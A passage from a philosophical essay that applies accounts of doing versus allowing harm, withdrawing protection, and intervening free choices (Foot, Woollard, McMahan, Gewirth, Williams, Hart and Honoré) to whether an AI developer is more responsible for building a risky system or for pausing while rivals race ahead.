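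Frances Howard-Snyder's case of Franz, the SS officer whose colleague Hans would have taken his place, is a serious problem for these tests. By the first test Kagan examined, Franz merely allowed the prisoner's death, which is absurd. Imagining only that Franz was absent that day doesn't solve the problem, since Hans would still have stepped in. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that a revised form of the case also counts against Donagan's test.

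Howard-Snyder used a second case against Bennett. An assassin named Sassan is about to shoot Victor. Another assassin, Baxter, is watching from across the street and will shoot Victor himself if Sassan hesitates. Sassan knows this, and knows that he could turn his gun on Baxter instead. He thinks of doing so, but suppresses the thought because he is committed to killing Victor. He fires, and Victor dies instantly.

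Most of the ways Sassan could have moved would have ended with Victor dead, because Baxter would have killed him. By Bennett's test, Sassan's contribution is therefore negative, as if he had merely let Victor die. But Sassan pulled the trigger, and his bullet killed Victor. Woollard observes that the other tests of this family also fail in this case. If Sassan had fallen asleep, Baxter would have fired, and if Sassan had never existed, Baxter or some other assassin would probably have killed Victor.

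Bennett replied that we should describe the outcome more exactly, as Victor's death at a certain moment. Most of what Sassan could have done would have given Victor slightly longer to live. Howard-Snyder answered by changing the case so that Victor is exposed for only a fraction of a second and Baxter has a faster gun. Baxter can then wait until Sassan has missed his last chance and still kill Victor at the same moment.

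Saying that Sassan made the difference to which bullet killed Victor also fails, because Howard-Snyder can give Baxter a switch that fires Sassan's gun, so that the same bullet would have killed Victor anyway. Nor does it help to say that Sassan made the difference to whether Victor died by Sassan's hand, because the test was supposed to tell us whether Sassan killed him. Bennett could still insist that making a positive contribution is not exactly the same as killing. If so, his distinction is not the one between doing and allowing, and a developer has little reason to use it.

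Woollard thinks all these tests rest on a false assumption, that whoever does or allows a harm must make the difference to whether it happens. Suppose Baxter stands behind a bulletproof shield, so that Sassan can't stop him. Victor will die whatever Sassan does, but Sassan still does the harm if he shoots Victor.

On Foot's approach, Sassan clearly did the killing, because two sequences could have killed Victor and Sassan started the one that did. Quinn's test gives the same result, since his most direct contribution was pulling the trigger. Woollard adds that if Sassan had made a daisy chain and left the killing to Baxter, his most direct contribution would have been a failure to act, and he would only have allowed the death. Building and pausing differ in the same way. A developer whose own system causes a catastrophe has done it, even if a rival was about to launch a system with the same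 flaw on the same day. If the developer had paused and the rival's system had caused the catastrophe, the developer would have allowed it.

A sufficiently strange replacement may also be a problem for Woollard's detailed account. Blair imagines that Jones has rigged a gunman's weapon so that, if the gunman decides not to fire, it fires anyway at the moment he would have fired. No later event then seems to depend on the gunman's choice. Woollard answers that a closer look will always find some link that does, such as the pressure of a finger on the trigger. Blair suspects that one could always invent a more elaborate mechanism to replace that link too. But Blair takes it as obvious that the gunman has done harm, so the dispute is about whether Woollard can explain that verdict, and it doesn't excuse the gunman.

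If a developer's own system causes a catastrophe, the developer has therefore done it rather than allowed it, even if it would have happened anyway. This is true even where the developer's marginal risk is negative, as in the worked example, though marginal risk still matters for comparing outcomes.

### Acting and standing still

A person can do harm by doing nothing, or allow it by taking an action. Foot pointed out that an actor who fails to turn up for a performance spoils it, and doesn't merely allow it to be spoiled. Bennett described a benefactor who lets a starving child die by ringing an attorney to cancel a regular payment. The call is an action, but most people would say that the benefactor allowed the death.

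Staying still can count as either doing harm or allowing it. In Quinn's version of a case from Bennett, Henry is in a sealed room full of metallic dust. If he doesn't move, the dust will settle and complete an electric circuit, causing an explosion that kills Bill. Most people think Henry merely allows Bill's death, although by Bennett's test his stillness is a positive contribution, since any movement would have saved Bill. But someone who finds himself sitting on another person's chest and stays there until she suffocates has killed her, even though he didn't move.

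Whether a pause counts as doing or allowing harm depends on how the developer's conduct is connected to the harm. Neither the fact that the developer has stopped working nor the amount of activity it takes to wind down a large project decides this alone.

A pause also leaves in place whatever the developer has already released. Suppose someone poisons a teapot in the morning and could still warn the person who will drink from it in the afternoon. Keeping silent seems worse than failing to save a stranger, though it would not be a second poisoning. Hanna argues, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the poisoner must warn this one victim even if the time could have saved five strangers from drowning. But the poisoner may not drive over an innocent person to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink. Failing to prevent harm from one's own earlier act seems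 to fall between doing harm and merely allowing it.

The 0% in the table's pause row is for a developer with no dangerous system already in use. A developer that does have one has a stronger duty to withdraw it than to stop a rival's system.

### Harms that were only likely

Because the developer's system has only a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, one passage in Bennett might seem to imply that the developer would not have killed anyone if a catastrophe occurred. He imagined opening the gate at a railway crossing and so raising someone's chance of being hit by a train from zero to 10%. If a train does hit them, he said, opening the gate contributed positively to the death but was not a killing, because the probability was too low.

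The railway case seems different because a train does the killing and the person at the gate only exposes someone to it. The low probability of death can't explain the difference. A man who fires at a stranger with one of a revolver's twenty chambers loaded has plainly killed them if the gun goes off, just as the poisoner killed his victim even though the doses might have failed. Bennett still placed opening the gate on the positive side of his line, so he gives the developer no grounds for saying it merely allowed the catastrophe.

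A high probability doesn't turn allowing into doing either. If only one person can water a plant and they don't, its death is certain, but they have still only let it die. The 15% in the pause row is three times the developer's own 5%. That difference matters a great deal to the choice, but it doesn't make the rival's catastrophe something the developer does.

Woollard considers cases where an agent makes an existing danger worse, such as when a rock has a 50% chance of killing someone until the agent's intervention makes the death certain. She thinks the agent does harm in most such cases, but that this depends partly on whether they make the death certain themselves or only prevent something else from keeping it uncertain. A pause that raises the risk from rivals from 5% to 15% is closer to the second kind of case, since the developer does not itself act on the rivals' systems.

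### Applying the tests to both choices

| Test | The developer builds and its own system causes the catastrophe | The developer pauses and a rival's system causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Foot: did the developer start or sustain the harmful sequence? | Done | Allowed |
| Quinn: was its most direct contribution an action? | Done | Allowed, unless the pause actively removes a protection |
| Kagan's first test: would the harm have happened if the developer had never existed? | Done, unless a rival would have caused the same harm | Allowed, unless the developer's past work made the rival dangerous |
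| Bennett: would most of its other options have led to the harm? | Done, unless a rival stood ready to cause the same harm | Allowed, if most of its options would have left the rival unchecked |
| Woollard: does an unbroken chain of substantial facts lead from the developer to the harm? | Done | Allowed, unless the pause removes a protection that belongs to the victims |

Franz and Sassan discredit the exceptions in the middle column. Without those exceptions, all five tests imply that a developer whose own system causes the catastrophe has done it. This assumes that the system is a thing, like the boulder or the bullet. The verdict might change if an AI system's own agency made it more like Baxter than like Baxter's gun. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woollard has argued that how the distinction applies to people who design machines depends partly on norms and conventions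 that don't exist yet.

The tests agree about the pause only in the simplest case, where the developer stops building and everything else stays in place. The developer then allows the part of the danger it could have prevented, which is the extra 10 points in the worked example. The other 5 points of risk from rivals would have been there even if it had built, and it makes little sense to say that someone allowed a harm that would have happened in the same way whatever they did.

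The tests give different results if the developer's presence was protecting people and the pause removes that protection. Foot would still call this allowing, because she counts enabling harm as a form of allowing it. Quinn and Bennett would call it doing, because the developer actively removed something that would have stopped the harm. For Woollard, the answer depends on whose protection it was.

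## Deciding whether a pause removes a barrier against rivals

A developer that makes its rivals safer by competing with them protects people from those rivals, and a pause may end that protection. If Amodei is right that a careful company can lower the overall risk, losing that protection could explain the extra 10 points of risk in the worked example.

The moral case for pausing relies on the contrast between a 5% risk that the developer creates by building and a larger one that it only fails to prevent by pausing. If ending the protection counted as doing harm, the developer would be creating 10 percentage points of risk to avoid creating 5, and the doctrine of doing and allowing would favour building.

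### McMahan's three questions

Jeff McMahan, in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993), looked for the facts that make withdrawing protection a killing in some cases and a letting die in others. Woollard retells McMahan's best-known pair of cases in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*. In both, someone jumps from a burning building and a firefighter puts a self-standing net underneath. In one case, the jumper's enemy takes the net away while the firefighter's back is turned. In the other, the firefighter moves the net to another building to catch two people there. McMahan thinks the enemy kills the jumper, but the firefighter only lets the jumper die.

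The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another of his cases, in which a man has given his accountant full control of his money. Because of a misunderstanding, the accountant is about to sign away 10% of the man's income to save people in an impoverished village. The man phones and tells him not to. Calling is an action, but the man seems only to have declined to save the villagers.

McMahan explains these verdicts by arguing that removing protection counts as allowing harm only if the remover provided it and it either needs more from them or is not yet operating. Otherwise the remover does harm. The enemy did harm because someone else had provided the net. The firefighter allowed harm because he had provided the net himself and it had not yet caught anyone. The man also allowed harm, since his money had not yet reached the village.

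McMahan's *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) adds cases where the protection is already working. A swimmer is towing a drowning man to shore when the man panics and starts to drag him under, so the swimmer pushes him off. The swimmer lets the man die, because the rescue still depended on his efforts. But a worker who seals a cracked pipe full of toxic chemicals and removes the seal years later kills the person the chemicals poison, because the seal no longer depended on his efforts.

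McMahan says protection can need more from its provider even if the provider doesn't have to do anything, as long as it draws on the provider's resources, including political power. A leading AI company's influence over its rivals similarly depends on the company's resources, because it lasts only while the company uses money, staff time and computing power to keep its position. By McMahan's test, a company that gives up this influence allows whatever harm follows.

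### Four views of removed safety nets

Quinn and Bennett count every removal of a barrier as doing harm. In their favour, Jonathan Schaffer observed that in many guns, pulling the trigger fires the bullet by removing a barrier. But their view also implies that a doctor who takes one patient off a respirator to save five others does harm to that patient, whereas most people would say that the doctor lets the patient die.

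On the usual reading, Foot counts every removal of a barrier as allowing harm. The philosopher Samuel Rickless defends this view by arguing that the enemy's malice distorts our judgment of the burning-building case. He thinks a passer-by who moved the net to save five people would merely allow the jumper's death.

Woollard replies with two cases that involve no malice. In both, a man moves a net from under the jumper because his wife is trapped in another burning building. If the net is his own, he merely refuses to let the jumper use it. If it belongs to the jumper, he does harm, although his motive is the same. Woollard therefore agrees with McMahan that some removals are doings and others are allowings.

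Woollard admits that ownership does not explain everything. If the man took his own net away only to protect its expensive frame from the heat, many people would call it murder, but not if he had merely refused to put the net there. She explains this by saying that the difference between action and inaction matters morally, as well as the difference between doing and allowing. So withdrawing protection for a trivial reason may be worse than never offering it, even if both are ways of allowing harm.

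Suppose an innocent man is standing on a trapdoor with a noose around his neck, and someone pulls the lever. That person plainly kills him. But if they own the trapdoor, then they provided the barrier, and it depends on the continued use of their property, so McMahan's test may imply that they only let him die. Rickless better explains why this is killing. No threat was under way until the lever released the trapdoor, so pulling it started the fatal sequence. Likewise, a developer cannot show that it merely allows a harm just by pointing out that it owns the protection it removes.

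Other philosophers put such cases in a third category. Matthew Hanser calls them preventing people from being saved. He considers this no worse than allowing harm, other things being equal, unless the resources the victim needs belong to somebody else. Timothy Hall calls them denials of resources and thinks their morality depends largely on who has a right to the resource. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland call them enabling harm, where the agent does something relevant to the harm but no complete causal process connects the action to it. They argue that people must sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, and more still to avoid doing it. *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, by Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, reports experiments on ordinary judgments that provide some support for the separate category.

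### The objection to ownership

In *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005), Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu criticised McMahan's use of ownership. McMahan wanted to distinguish killing from letting die without relying on moral judgments, because it would be circular to classify an act as letting die because it is permissible and then call it permissible because it is letting die. But to say that resources "properly belong" to someone is to say that they may rightfully use them, which is a moral judgment. Persson and Savulescu suspect that McMahan calls some withdrawals of aid letting die because he already thinks they are permissible.

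On their own account, a person lets something happen only if it would also have happened had that person made no decision about it. Anyone who removes working life support therefore causes the death, no matter who owns the equipment, even though the patient dies of the disease. Their example of the problem is a man who bred some fish and then takes them out of his aquarium. By McMahan's test, he lets them die, because he was providing the water. But if a fish from the sea had slipped in among them, he would kill that one while letting the others die.

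Persson and Savulescu also reject the moral importance of the distinction. They imagine a machine that gives a dying patient a drug to which his body has adapted, so that he will die of shock if anyone switches it off. The doctors discover that the drug isn't prolonging his life, because his disease will kill him at the same moment anyway. Switching the machine off would kill him, but forbidding this would be unreasonable, and the doctors should do it if it would be even slightly better for him. This shows that killing can be easy to justify when the victim loses nothing by it. It is weaker evidence about an AI catastrophe, whose victims would otherwise have lived on.

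The objection to ownership is stronger, but a developer still needs to ask who is entitled to the protection. If people may withdraw their own help more freely than they may remove somebody else's, that matters to the choice whatever we call the withdrawal. The LessWrong essay *Shouldn't it matter to the victim* suggests more broadly that distinctions as intricate as Foot's and McMahan's may not correspond to any deep division in nature. That is a good reason not to base such a large decision on a classification that only one of these accounts supports.

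### Four ways of stepping back

The accounts agree about a company that only stops training new models, but they disagree about more active withdrawals.

| Conduct | Quinn and Bennett | Foot and Rickless | McMahan | Barry and Øverland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company stops training new models | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| It also switches off a safety service that it runs for others | Done | Allowed | Allowed | Enabled |
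| It also disables safety software that others already run themselves | Done | Allowed | Done | Enabled |
| A government lifts export controls that its predecessor set up | Done | Allowed | Allowed | Enabled |

When a company stops training, its influence fades because it no longer does the work that sustained that influence. Persson and Savulescu draw a relevant distinction in discussing Tony Bland, a patient in a persistent vegetative state whose feeding tube doctors removed after Britain's Law Lords authorised it. They argue that removing the tube caused his death, whereas not replacing the last bag of food when it ran out would have let him die. A company that stops training is like a doctor who doesn't replace the bag. It also doesn't remove a protection when it declines to build a system that might have defended people against its rivals.

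Suppose the company also runs a monitoring service that catches dangerous behaviour in its rivals' systems. If it switches the service off, McMahan would say that it allows the resulting harm, because the service needs the company's staff and computers every day. But if rivals run their own copies of the monitoring software and the company disables them remotely, it is like the worker who removed the seal from the pipe. The software was protecting people without further help from the company, so by McMahan's test the company does harm.

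Woollard's account gives less guidance here because her clearest cases involve a barrier that belongs to the victim. The copies of the software belong to the rivals, but nearly all the people those copies protect are outsiders.

In this case, the classification could change the decision. Suppose 6 of the extra 10 points of risk come from disabling the software and 4 from the company's lost influence. By McMahan's test, the company would do more harm by pausing (6 points) than by building (5 points). But the company can stop training without disabling the software. A developer that cites its safety tools as a reason not to pause should explain why it couldn't pause and keep supplying them. It might answer, perhaps correctly, that the tools will become outdated unless it works on the newest systems, but letting a tool become outdated counts as allowing harm on every account in the table.

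Suppose one government restricts exports of advanced computer chips to slow a rival country's AI companies, and the next government lifts the restrictions. Whether the new government does harm or allows it depends on whether it counts as the provider of a protection that others set up. McMahan holds that a successor in the same role can continue the predecessor's agency. If one doctor connects a patient to life support and the doctor on the next shift disconnects it, the second doctor lets the patient die, provided that the first doctor would also have been letting the patient die by disconnecting it for the same reason. Export controls also need officials to enforce them, so the new government merely allows the harm. An official who secretly let chips through would be more like the jumper's enemy.

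Hall's emphasis on rights suggests that this answer may be too lenient. The man in the village case withheld his own money, but a government holds its powers on behalf of the public. If citizens have a right to the protection, the government cannot withdraw it as freely as he could cancel a gift, even if withdrawing it technically counts as allowing harm.

A company that sells its computing power to a rival is in a different position, because it gives the rival the means to build rather than withdrawing protection from anyone. McMahan says that people let a victim die only if the victim was already at risk independently of anything they did. If the rival could not have built its system without those computers, the risk from that system depended on the sale, so the sale would not count as merely letting people die. Foot's account gives a similar result, because the sale sustains the harmful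 sequence.

So a company that pauses and then sells its idle computers to a rival to cover its costs may help to bring about a catastrophe it would otherwise only have allowed. If another seller was ready to supply the rival, the sale adds less danger, but the company has still contributed, just as Franz still tortured the prisoner although Hans could have replaced him. Renting out the computers is somewhat better, since the company can cut the rival off if it sees something alarming. How far the rival's own choices reduce the company's responsibility is a separate question.

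### When the developer helped to start the race

In the cases so far, the developer had no part in creating the danger from rivals. But a leading company may have helped to create it, and this changes McMahan's answer. McMahan says that if someone creates a threat, shields the victim from it and then withdraws the shield, the withdrawal is in itself a letting die, but it makes the earlier act a killing.

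Hanna's poisoner, who can still warn her victim about the teapot, has a similar history. She must save her own victim rather than a larger number of strangers, but she may not drive over anyone to give the warning. Unruh, in *Letting Climate Change*, explains why these two judgments are hard to combine. If failing to warn were as bad as killing, a poisoner with two victims could drive over one person to avoid killing two. If it were no worse than failing to save a stranger, she should leave her victim and rescue the larger number. We seem to need two principles, one giving more weight to our own actions than to other people's, and another giving more weight to what we do now than to what we did earlier.

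Persson finds neither principle satisfactory. He sees no reason why the present should matter so much, and he considers the other principle self-indulgent. His dilemma is awkward for a developer that wants to treat the danger it started as its own but also to refuse to do new harm to reduce it.

Unruh answers that people have special obligations to those they have wrongfully put at risk. These obligations are stronger than the ordinary duty to help strangers but weaker than the duty not to harm anyone, which fits both judgments about the poisoner. This reply also makes the poisoner's duty less self-indulgent, because she owes it to the person about to drink the tea.

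Unruh thinks the obligation can hold even if the poisoner was blameless, for instance because someone else had put the wrong label on a jar of arsenic. A developer could therefore have a duty to deal with the effects of work it published in good faith. But Unruh concedes it is hard to explain why our own part in a harm should matter as much as we intuitively think it does.

Unruh's main real-world example is climate change. Rich countries have already emitted carbon that will harm future generations unless someone acts. If these countries only stop adding to it, they still let their earlier emissions do harm. The same applies to a government that funds coal power stations and fifty years later declines to deal with the warming, even though different people are then in charge. Unruh holds that some institutions last long enough to be responsible for what they did earlier. By the same reasoning,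 an AI company remains responsible for what it did under executives who have since left, and a pause alone does not fulfil its duty, because its earlier work may continue to make other companies' systems more dangerous.

The developer's share of the danger depends on what it contributed. The clearest contribution would be a published method that a rival builds into a disastrous system, since we can trace the method from the developer's work to the harm. The link is weaker if the method was general knowledge that served many harmless purposes. Staff who learned their skills at the developer and then joined a rival also carry its work with them, but they chose to leave, and the developer does not own them. It bears more responsibility if it taught them techniques it knew were dangerous than if it merely gave them their first job.

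Competitive pressure is harder to classify. Suppose two drivers race through a town, and one drops out shortly before the other hits a pedestrian. The driver who dropped out did no harm by doing so. But he helped to start the race, so he had more reason than a bystander to try to stop the other driver. A leading AI company is in a similar position because, as Amodei has conceded, being ahead speeds up the whole field. That gives the company a reason to get its rivals to slow down, but it would be strange to conclude that it must therefore keep racing.

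The worked example also shows why past contributions rarely favour building. Suppose the developer's earlier work accounts for a fifth of the danger from rivals, whether the developer pauses or builds. If it pauses, that is 3 of the rivals' 15 points. If it builds, that is 1 of the rivals' 5 points, but its new system adds 5 more, making 6. So even if old contributions counted as much as new harm, which Unruh denies, the developer would be responsible for more risk if it built. Building would leave it responsible for less risk only if its earlier work accounted for more than half of the danger from rivals.

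A developer that helped start the race usually has safer ways to meet its obligation than building another dangerous system. It cannot take back a method it published, but it can tell others about the method's weaknesses and pay for defences against its misuse. It can keep its safety tools running during a pause and refuse to sell computing power to careless companies. If its lead has pressured competitors, it can offer to slow down with them and support laws that bind them all.

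Even if none of this would be enough and only building could contain the danger the developer helped to create, its past contributions do not seem by themselves to permit new harm. The poisoner, after all, may not drive over someone even when there is no other way to reach the teapot. The comparison is imperfect because the person in the road gains nothing from the poisoner's journey, while building might reduce the danger even to the people it puts at risk. But if that benefit makes building permissible, it would also do so for a developer that had no part in starting the race.

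A harder problem arises if the developer has already begun. Unruh discusses a case from Hanna in which someone has set off a threat to five people. She presses a button that will save them but kill one other person, then finds a second button that would cancel both effects. Hanna thinks that anyone who considers it wrong to press the first button should tell her to press the second. Unruh suggests one could reply that the five are now safe and pressing the second button would endanger them again.

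A developer might train a new system to counter the race it started. Until the system launches, nobody depends on it for protection, so stopping does not put anyone back in danger in the way Unruh describes. Once hospitals or power companies rely on it to block attacks by rivals' systems, switching it off would expose them again, so the developer may have to keep that defence running while it stops work on anything more powerful.

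## Deciding what a rival's free choice changes

A rival that launches a dangerous system after a pause could have chosen not to. Many people believe that such a free choice moves responsibility for the result to whoever makes it. If so, a developer that pauses would not be responsible for the extra 10 points of risk, even though it foresaw them. But some catastrophes its own system might cause also depend on someone else's choice, such as a terrorist's decision to use it to make a weapon, and the same reasoning might excuse the developer for those too.

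### Gewirth's principle of the intervening action

Alan Gewirth defended an extreme version of this idea in a 1981 essay, reprinted in *Rights* (1992). In his example, terrorists threaten to destroy a city with a nuclear bomb unless a man named Abrams tortures his own mother to death. Gewirth held that Abrams must refuse, because his mother has an absolute right not to be tortured to death by her son. But the thousands of people in the city also have a right to life, so Gewirth had to show that Abrams does not violate it by refusing.

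Gewirth thought the usual arguments for excusing Abrams failed. One is that Abrams does not intend the deaths in the city, but industrialists who release poisonous chemicals are responsible for the resulting deaths even though they don't intend them. Another is that Abrams merely lets the people in the city die, but someone who won't throw a rope to a drowning man is culpable too. Gewirth therefore did not think that the distinction between doing and allowing could excuse Abrams by itself.

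Instead he relied on his "principle of the intervening action". When one person's conduct leads to a harm only through a second person's action, the first is not morally responsible if the second knew the relevant circumstances and either intended the harm or caused it recklessly. Under this principle, the terrorists alone are responsible, because the bomb goes off only if they set it off. Gewirth compared Abrams to Martin Luther King, whose critics blamed him for the riots and deaths that followed civil rights demonstrations. By the principle, King's opponents were responsible for those riots and deaths.

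A rival that launches a system despite clear warnings is reckless, so under Gewirth's principle a developer that had paused would not be responsible for the resulting catastrophe. But the principle does not cover a rival that takes reasonable care and still loses control of its system. Even a careful developer has a 5% risk of causing a catastrophe, so part of the rivals' 15% risk may come from careful companies and fall outside the principle.

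Gewirth thought that Abrams would still have to try to protect the city if he refused. Abrams and the authorities should try to negotiate with the terrorists while searching for the bomb, and remember that people who make such threats may not keep their word. If all this fails, Abrams should probably still refuse, according to *Gewirth on Absolute Rights* (2022), a set of Pomona College class notes. A developer that pauses for Gewirth's reasons would likewise have to keep working against the danger from its rivals, for instance by publishing evidence of it.

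Green (2007), in *Gewirth's absolutism*, tested the principle on other versions of the case, including one where the terrorists demand something much less important. Gewirth thought that if someone threatens to kill hostages unless we break a minor promise, we should obviously break it. But if the killers alone are responsible for the hostages' deaths, it is hard to see what we would be responsible for if we kept the promise. One could limit the principle to cases where giving in would violate someone's rights. An objection in Pomona College's notes is that if the principle gives the wrong answers elsewhere, we need a reason to trust it in those cases.

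In Green's other version, Abrams gives in. His deliberate act then comes between the terrorists' threat and his mother's death, so the principle seems to clear the terrorists of responsibility for her death. That can't be right, since they forced the choice on him. Both versions are problems for the principle because it allows only one party to be responsible.

### George and Jim

Bernard Williams made a more modest claim in Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), while arguing against negative responsibility, the view that we are just as responsible for what we allow or fail to prevent as for what we do. Williams thought that consequentialists have to accept this view because they judge acts only by their outcomes, so it makes no difference to them whether an outcome comes about through another person's choice.

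In one of his examples, a chemist named George is struggling to support a young family. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man without scruples, who would probably pursue the research with more zeal. The colleague admits that this man's zeal is part of his reason for approaching George.

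In the other example, Jim is on a botanical expedition in South America when he comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty captives as a warning to protesters. The captain offers him, as a guest, the privilege of shooting one captive himself. If Jim accepts, the others will go free. If he refuses, a soldier named Pedro will shoot all twenty. The captives beg Jim to accept.

Williams said a utilitarian would find it obvious that George should take the job and that Jim should shoot. He thought this was wrong about George and probably right about Jim, though not obviously so. He was defending the idea that each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves. If Jim refuses, he does not make Pedro shoot. A captain who told him "you leave me with no alternative" would be lying, because the soldiers have their own plans and Jim's refusal only leaves them free to carry out those plans.

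Williams also objected that negative responsibility lets other people's plans determine how we must live. George would have to give up a conviction central to his life just because someone else is keen on weapons research. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity, meaning the connection between a person's deepest commitments and their actions.

The case for a careful AI company staying in the race resembles the older chemist's case for hiring George. Both rest on the claims that the work will go on anyway and that it is better in cautious hands. But the integrity objection depends on what a person has committed their life to. An engineer who dreads advanced AI might feel as George does about building it, while a colleague who has spent twenty years trying to make AI safe might feel the same way about stopping. So the objection can explain why someone may refuse to work on a system,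 but it gives less guidance to a company whose staff have opposite commitments.

The stakes in the worked example are also closer to Jim's than to George's, and in Jim's case Williams thought that saving more lives was probably the right choice. He allowed that Jim would be responsible "in some sense" for the twenty deaths if he refused. A developer can therefore cite Williams for the view that it is less responsible for what rivals do than for what it does, but not for the view that it can ignore what rivals do.

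### How a free act breaks the chain in law

Courts have decided many cases in which one person's conduct led to harm through another's choice. Gewirth cited the most influential account of these cases, *Causation in the Law* (1959) by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on English criminal law, quotes their rule. Under this rule, a "free, deliberate, and informed intervention" by a second person, who means to exploit the situation and is not acting together with the first, normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility. In *Kennedy*, Britain's highest court applied this idea to a man who supplied heroin to another adult, who injected himself and died. The court held that the supplier had not caused the death.

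The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes when a later person's act breaks the chain of causation in English and American law. The later person must be a responsible agent, so a young child doesn't qualify. They must act voluntarily, without coercion, and independently of any motive the first person supplied. They must usually intend the harm, though recklessness is sometimes enough and negligence is not.

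A rival AI company that launches a system after a pause might fail the test on intention, since it probably wouldn't want a catastrophe. The condition on motive matters too. If the rival was racing for profit before the pause and carries on for the same reason, the pause gave it no new motive. But if the developer had told investors that whoever built the system first would dominate the world economy, the developer might have supplied some of the rival's motive.

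Hart and Honoré also recognised cases where the first person stays liable even though somebody else acted freely. One exception applies when the first person had a duty to guard against the kind of act that occurred. In an English case of 1948, a decorator left a client's house unlocked when he went out, and a thief stole her jewellery. The decorator had to pay for it because the purpose of locking the door was to keep thieves out. Another exception covers people who carelessly supply the means of doing harm, such as someone who lends a car to a driver they know to be reckless. *Kennedy* limits this exception, but the man who died in that case had chosen to take the drug, whereas the victims of an AI catastrophe would have made no such choice.

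It can also matter whether the later act was foreseeable. In *Wallace*, a woman poured acid over her sleeping former lover to disfigure him. He was left in constant pain with no hope of recovery, and obtained euthanasia in Belgium, where it was legal. The trial judge thought that his decision and his doctors' decision had broken the chain of causation. The Court of Appeal disagreed and said the jury should consider whether it was reasonably foreseeable that he would end his life because of his injuries. The jury convicted her of causing grievous bodily harm with intent, but not of murder.

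*Novus Actus and Beyond* prefers an approach from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who saw nothing mysterious in one person causing another's voluntary act. Feinberg thought that the more expected an act was, the less likely it was to break the chain of causation. He also asked how strong a push the second person needed. If a slight push is enough, the act belongs mostly to the person who does it. The acid victim needed a strong one. He had clung to life for months, and only the ruin of his body and prospects made him want to die, so his decision belonged to his attacker as well as to him.

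Feinberg's two tests give different results for a pause. The rival's launch is predictable, since the earlier forecast gave a 75% chance that some rival would build a dangerous system. But the rival hardly needed a push, because it wanted to build anyway. *Novus Actus and Beyond* says that a small push does not excuse someone who deliberately exploits another person's known weaknesses. A developer that pauses in good faith isn't exploiting anything, so the rival is mainly responsible for its own launch.

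### Transferred and shared responsibility

Under Gewirth's principle, the second person's action transfers all responsibility from the first person to the second. But two people can also share responsibility for the same harm, and English courts have often decided cases this way. In one, a suspect used a hostage as a shield, and a police officer shot and killed the hostage. The police were liable for negligence, but the suspect was still a legal cause of the death, despite the officer's decision to fire.

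The law doesn't always treat the first person so strictly. Blomberg describes a case with characters from the television series *The Wire*. Stringer wants Mouzone dead, so he tells Omar that Mouzone murdered someone Omar loved. As Stringer expects, Omar freely decides to take revenge and shoots Mouzone. Blomberg knows of no legal system that would convict Stringer of anything. Yet Stringer meant to bring about a killing, and it would be odd to think him morally innocent because Omar could have chosen not to shoot. The condition on motive in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's list seems to fit this moral judgment better, since Stringer gave Omar his motive.

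Michael Zimmerman, in his 1985 article *Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility*, likewise denied that a later person's free choice in itself reduces an earlier person's responsibility. If he is right, the fact that a rival chose freely isn't enough to excuse a developer that pauses. The developer can instead point out that it didn't want the rival to launch, didn't encourage it and gave it nothing to build with. These facts distinguish the developer from Stringer, and would do so equally if the rival had acted by reflex.

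Consequentialists go further and treat a predictable choice as a fact to plan around like any other. People lock their doors because they expect that some people will freely choose to steal, even though the theft would be the thief's responsibility. On this view, the rival's freedom gives the developer no reason to take the 15% out of the table.

A householder who forgets to lock the door hasn't stolen anything, and we hold the burglar more responsible for the theft. The developer can likewise include rivals' choices in its forecast without accepting negative responsibility for them.

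Gewirth quotes Foot's reason for not letting other people's choices count for everything. If we had to do something wrong whenever somebody would otherwise do worse, anyone could control us by threatening to do worse. Rivals in the AI race can have the same effect without threatening anybody. If the danger from rivals after a pause rose from 15% to 30%, and building would still cut it to 5%, a developer that considered only outcomes could justify up to 25% risk from its own system instead of 10%. The most reckless company would then determine how much danger all the others may create. Gewirth found Foot's point less useful when people's lives are at stake on both sides of the choice, as they are for the developer.

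So a rival's free choice gives the developer at most a partial excuse. If a company ignored every warning and harmed people, their main complaint would be against that company. They could still ask why the developer didn't do more to stop it, and the answer would depend on what else the developer could have done without endangering them itself.

### Applying the principle to both choices

If someone else's free choice excuses a developer that pauses, it should also excuse one that builds, whenever the harm comes through a user's free choice. A terrorist who uses the model to help make a biological weapon meets Gewirth's conditions better than a rival company does, because the terrorist understands the circumstances and wants people to die.

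Suppose 2 of the developer's 5 points of risk come from misuse by other people and 3 from losing control of the system. The table shows how many points the developer would be responsible for under Gewirth's principle, assuming the rivals are reckless enough for the principle to cover them. It leaves out the 5 points that rivals pose even if the developer builds.

| Where the developer applies the principle | If it builds | If it pauses |
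|---|---|---|
| To neither choice | 5 points | 10 points |
| Only to pausing | 5 points | 0 points |
| Only to building | 3 points | 10 points |
| To both choices | 3 points | 0 points |

The middle two rows are both mistakes, in which someone applies the principle only where it helps their case. A critic of AI companies might say rivals alone would be to blame for what follows a pause, but blame the developer for everything terrorists do with its model. A company might say it can't be responsible for criminals who misuse its product, but claim it must build because it would otherwise be responsible for what its rivals did.

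The last row is consistent and favours pausing, but it would do so even if the danger from rivals rose to 90%. This is another reason to think that free choices reduce responsibility without removing it. Suppose the developer keeps a fraction *f* of the responsibility whenever someone else's free choice comes between its conduct and the harm. It is then responsible for 3 + 2*f* points if it builds and 10*f* points if it pauses, which are equal when *f* is three-eighths. So if doing harm gets no extra weight over allowing it, pausing leaves the developer responsible for less only if the rivals' freedom removes more than five-eighths of its responsibility.

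The formula treats the terrorist and the rival alike, even though the terrorist uses the developer's own model and the rival uses a system it built itself. Under the exception for supplied means, the developer might keep all its responsibility for misuse, which would bring the total for building back to 5 points. Pausing would then leave the developer with a lower total if rivals' freedom removed more than half of its responsibility.

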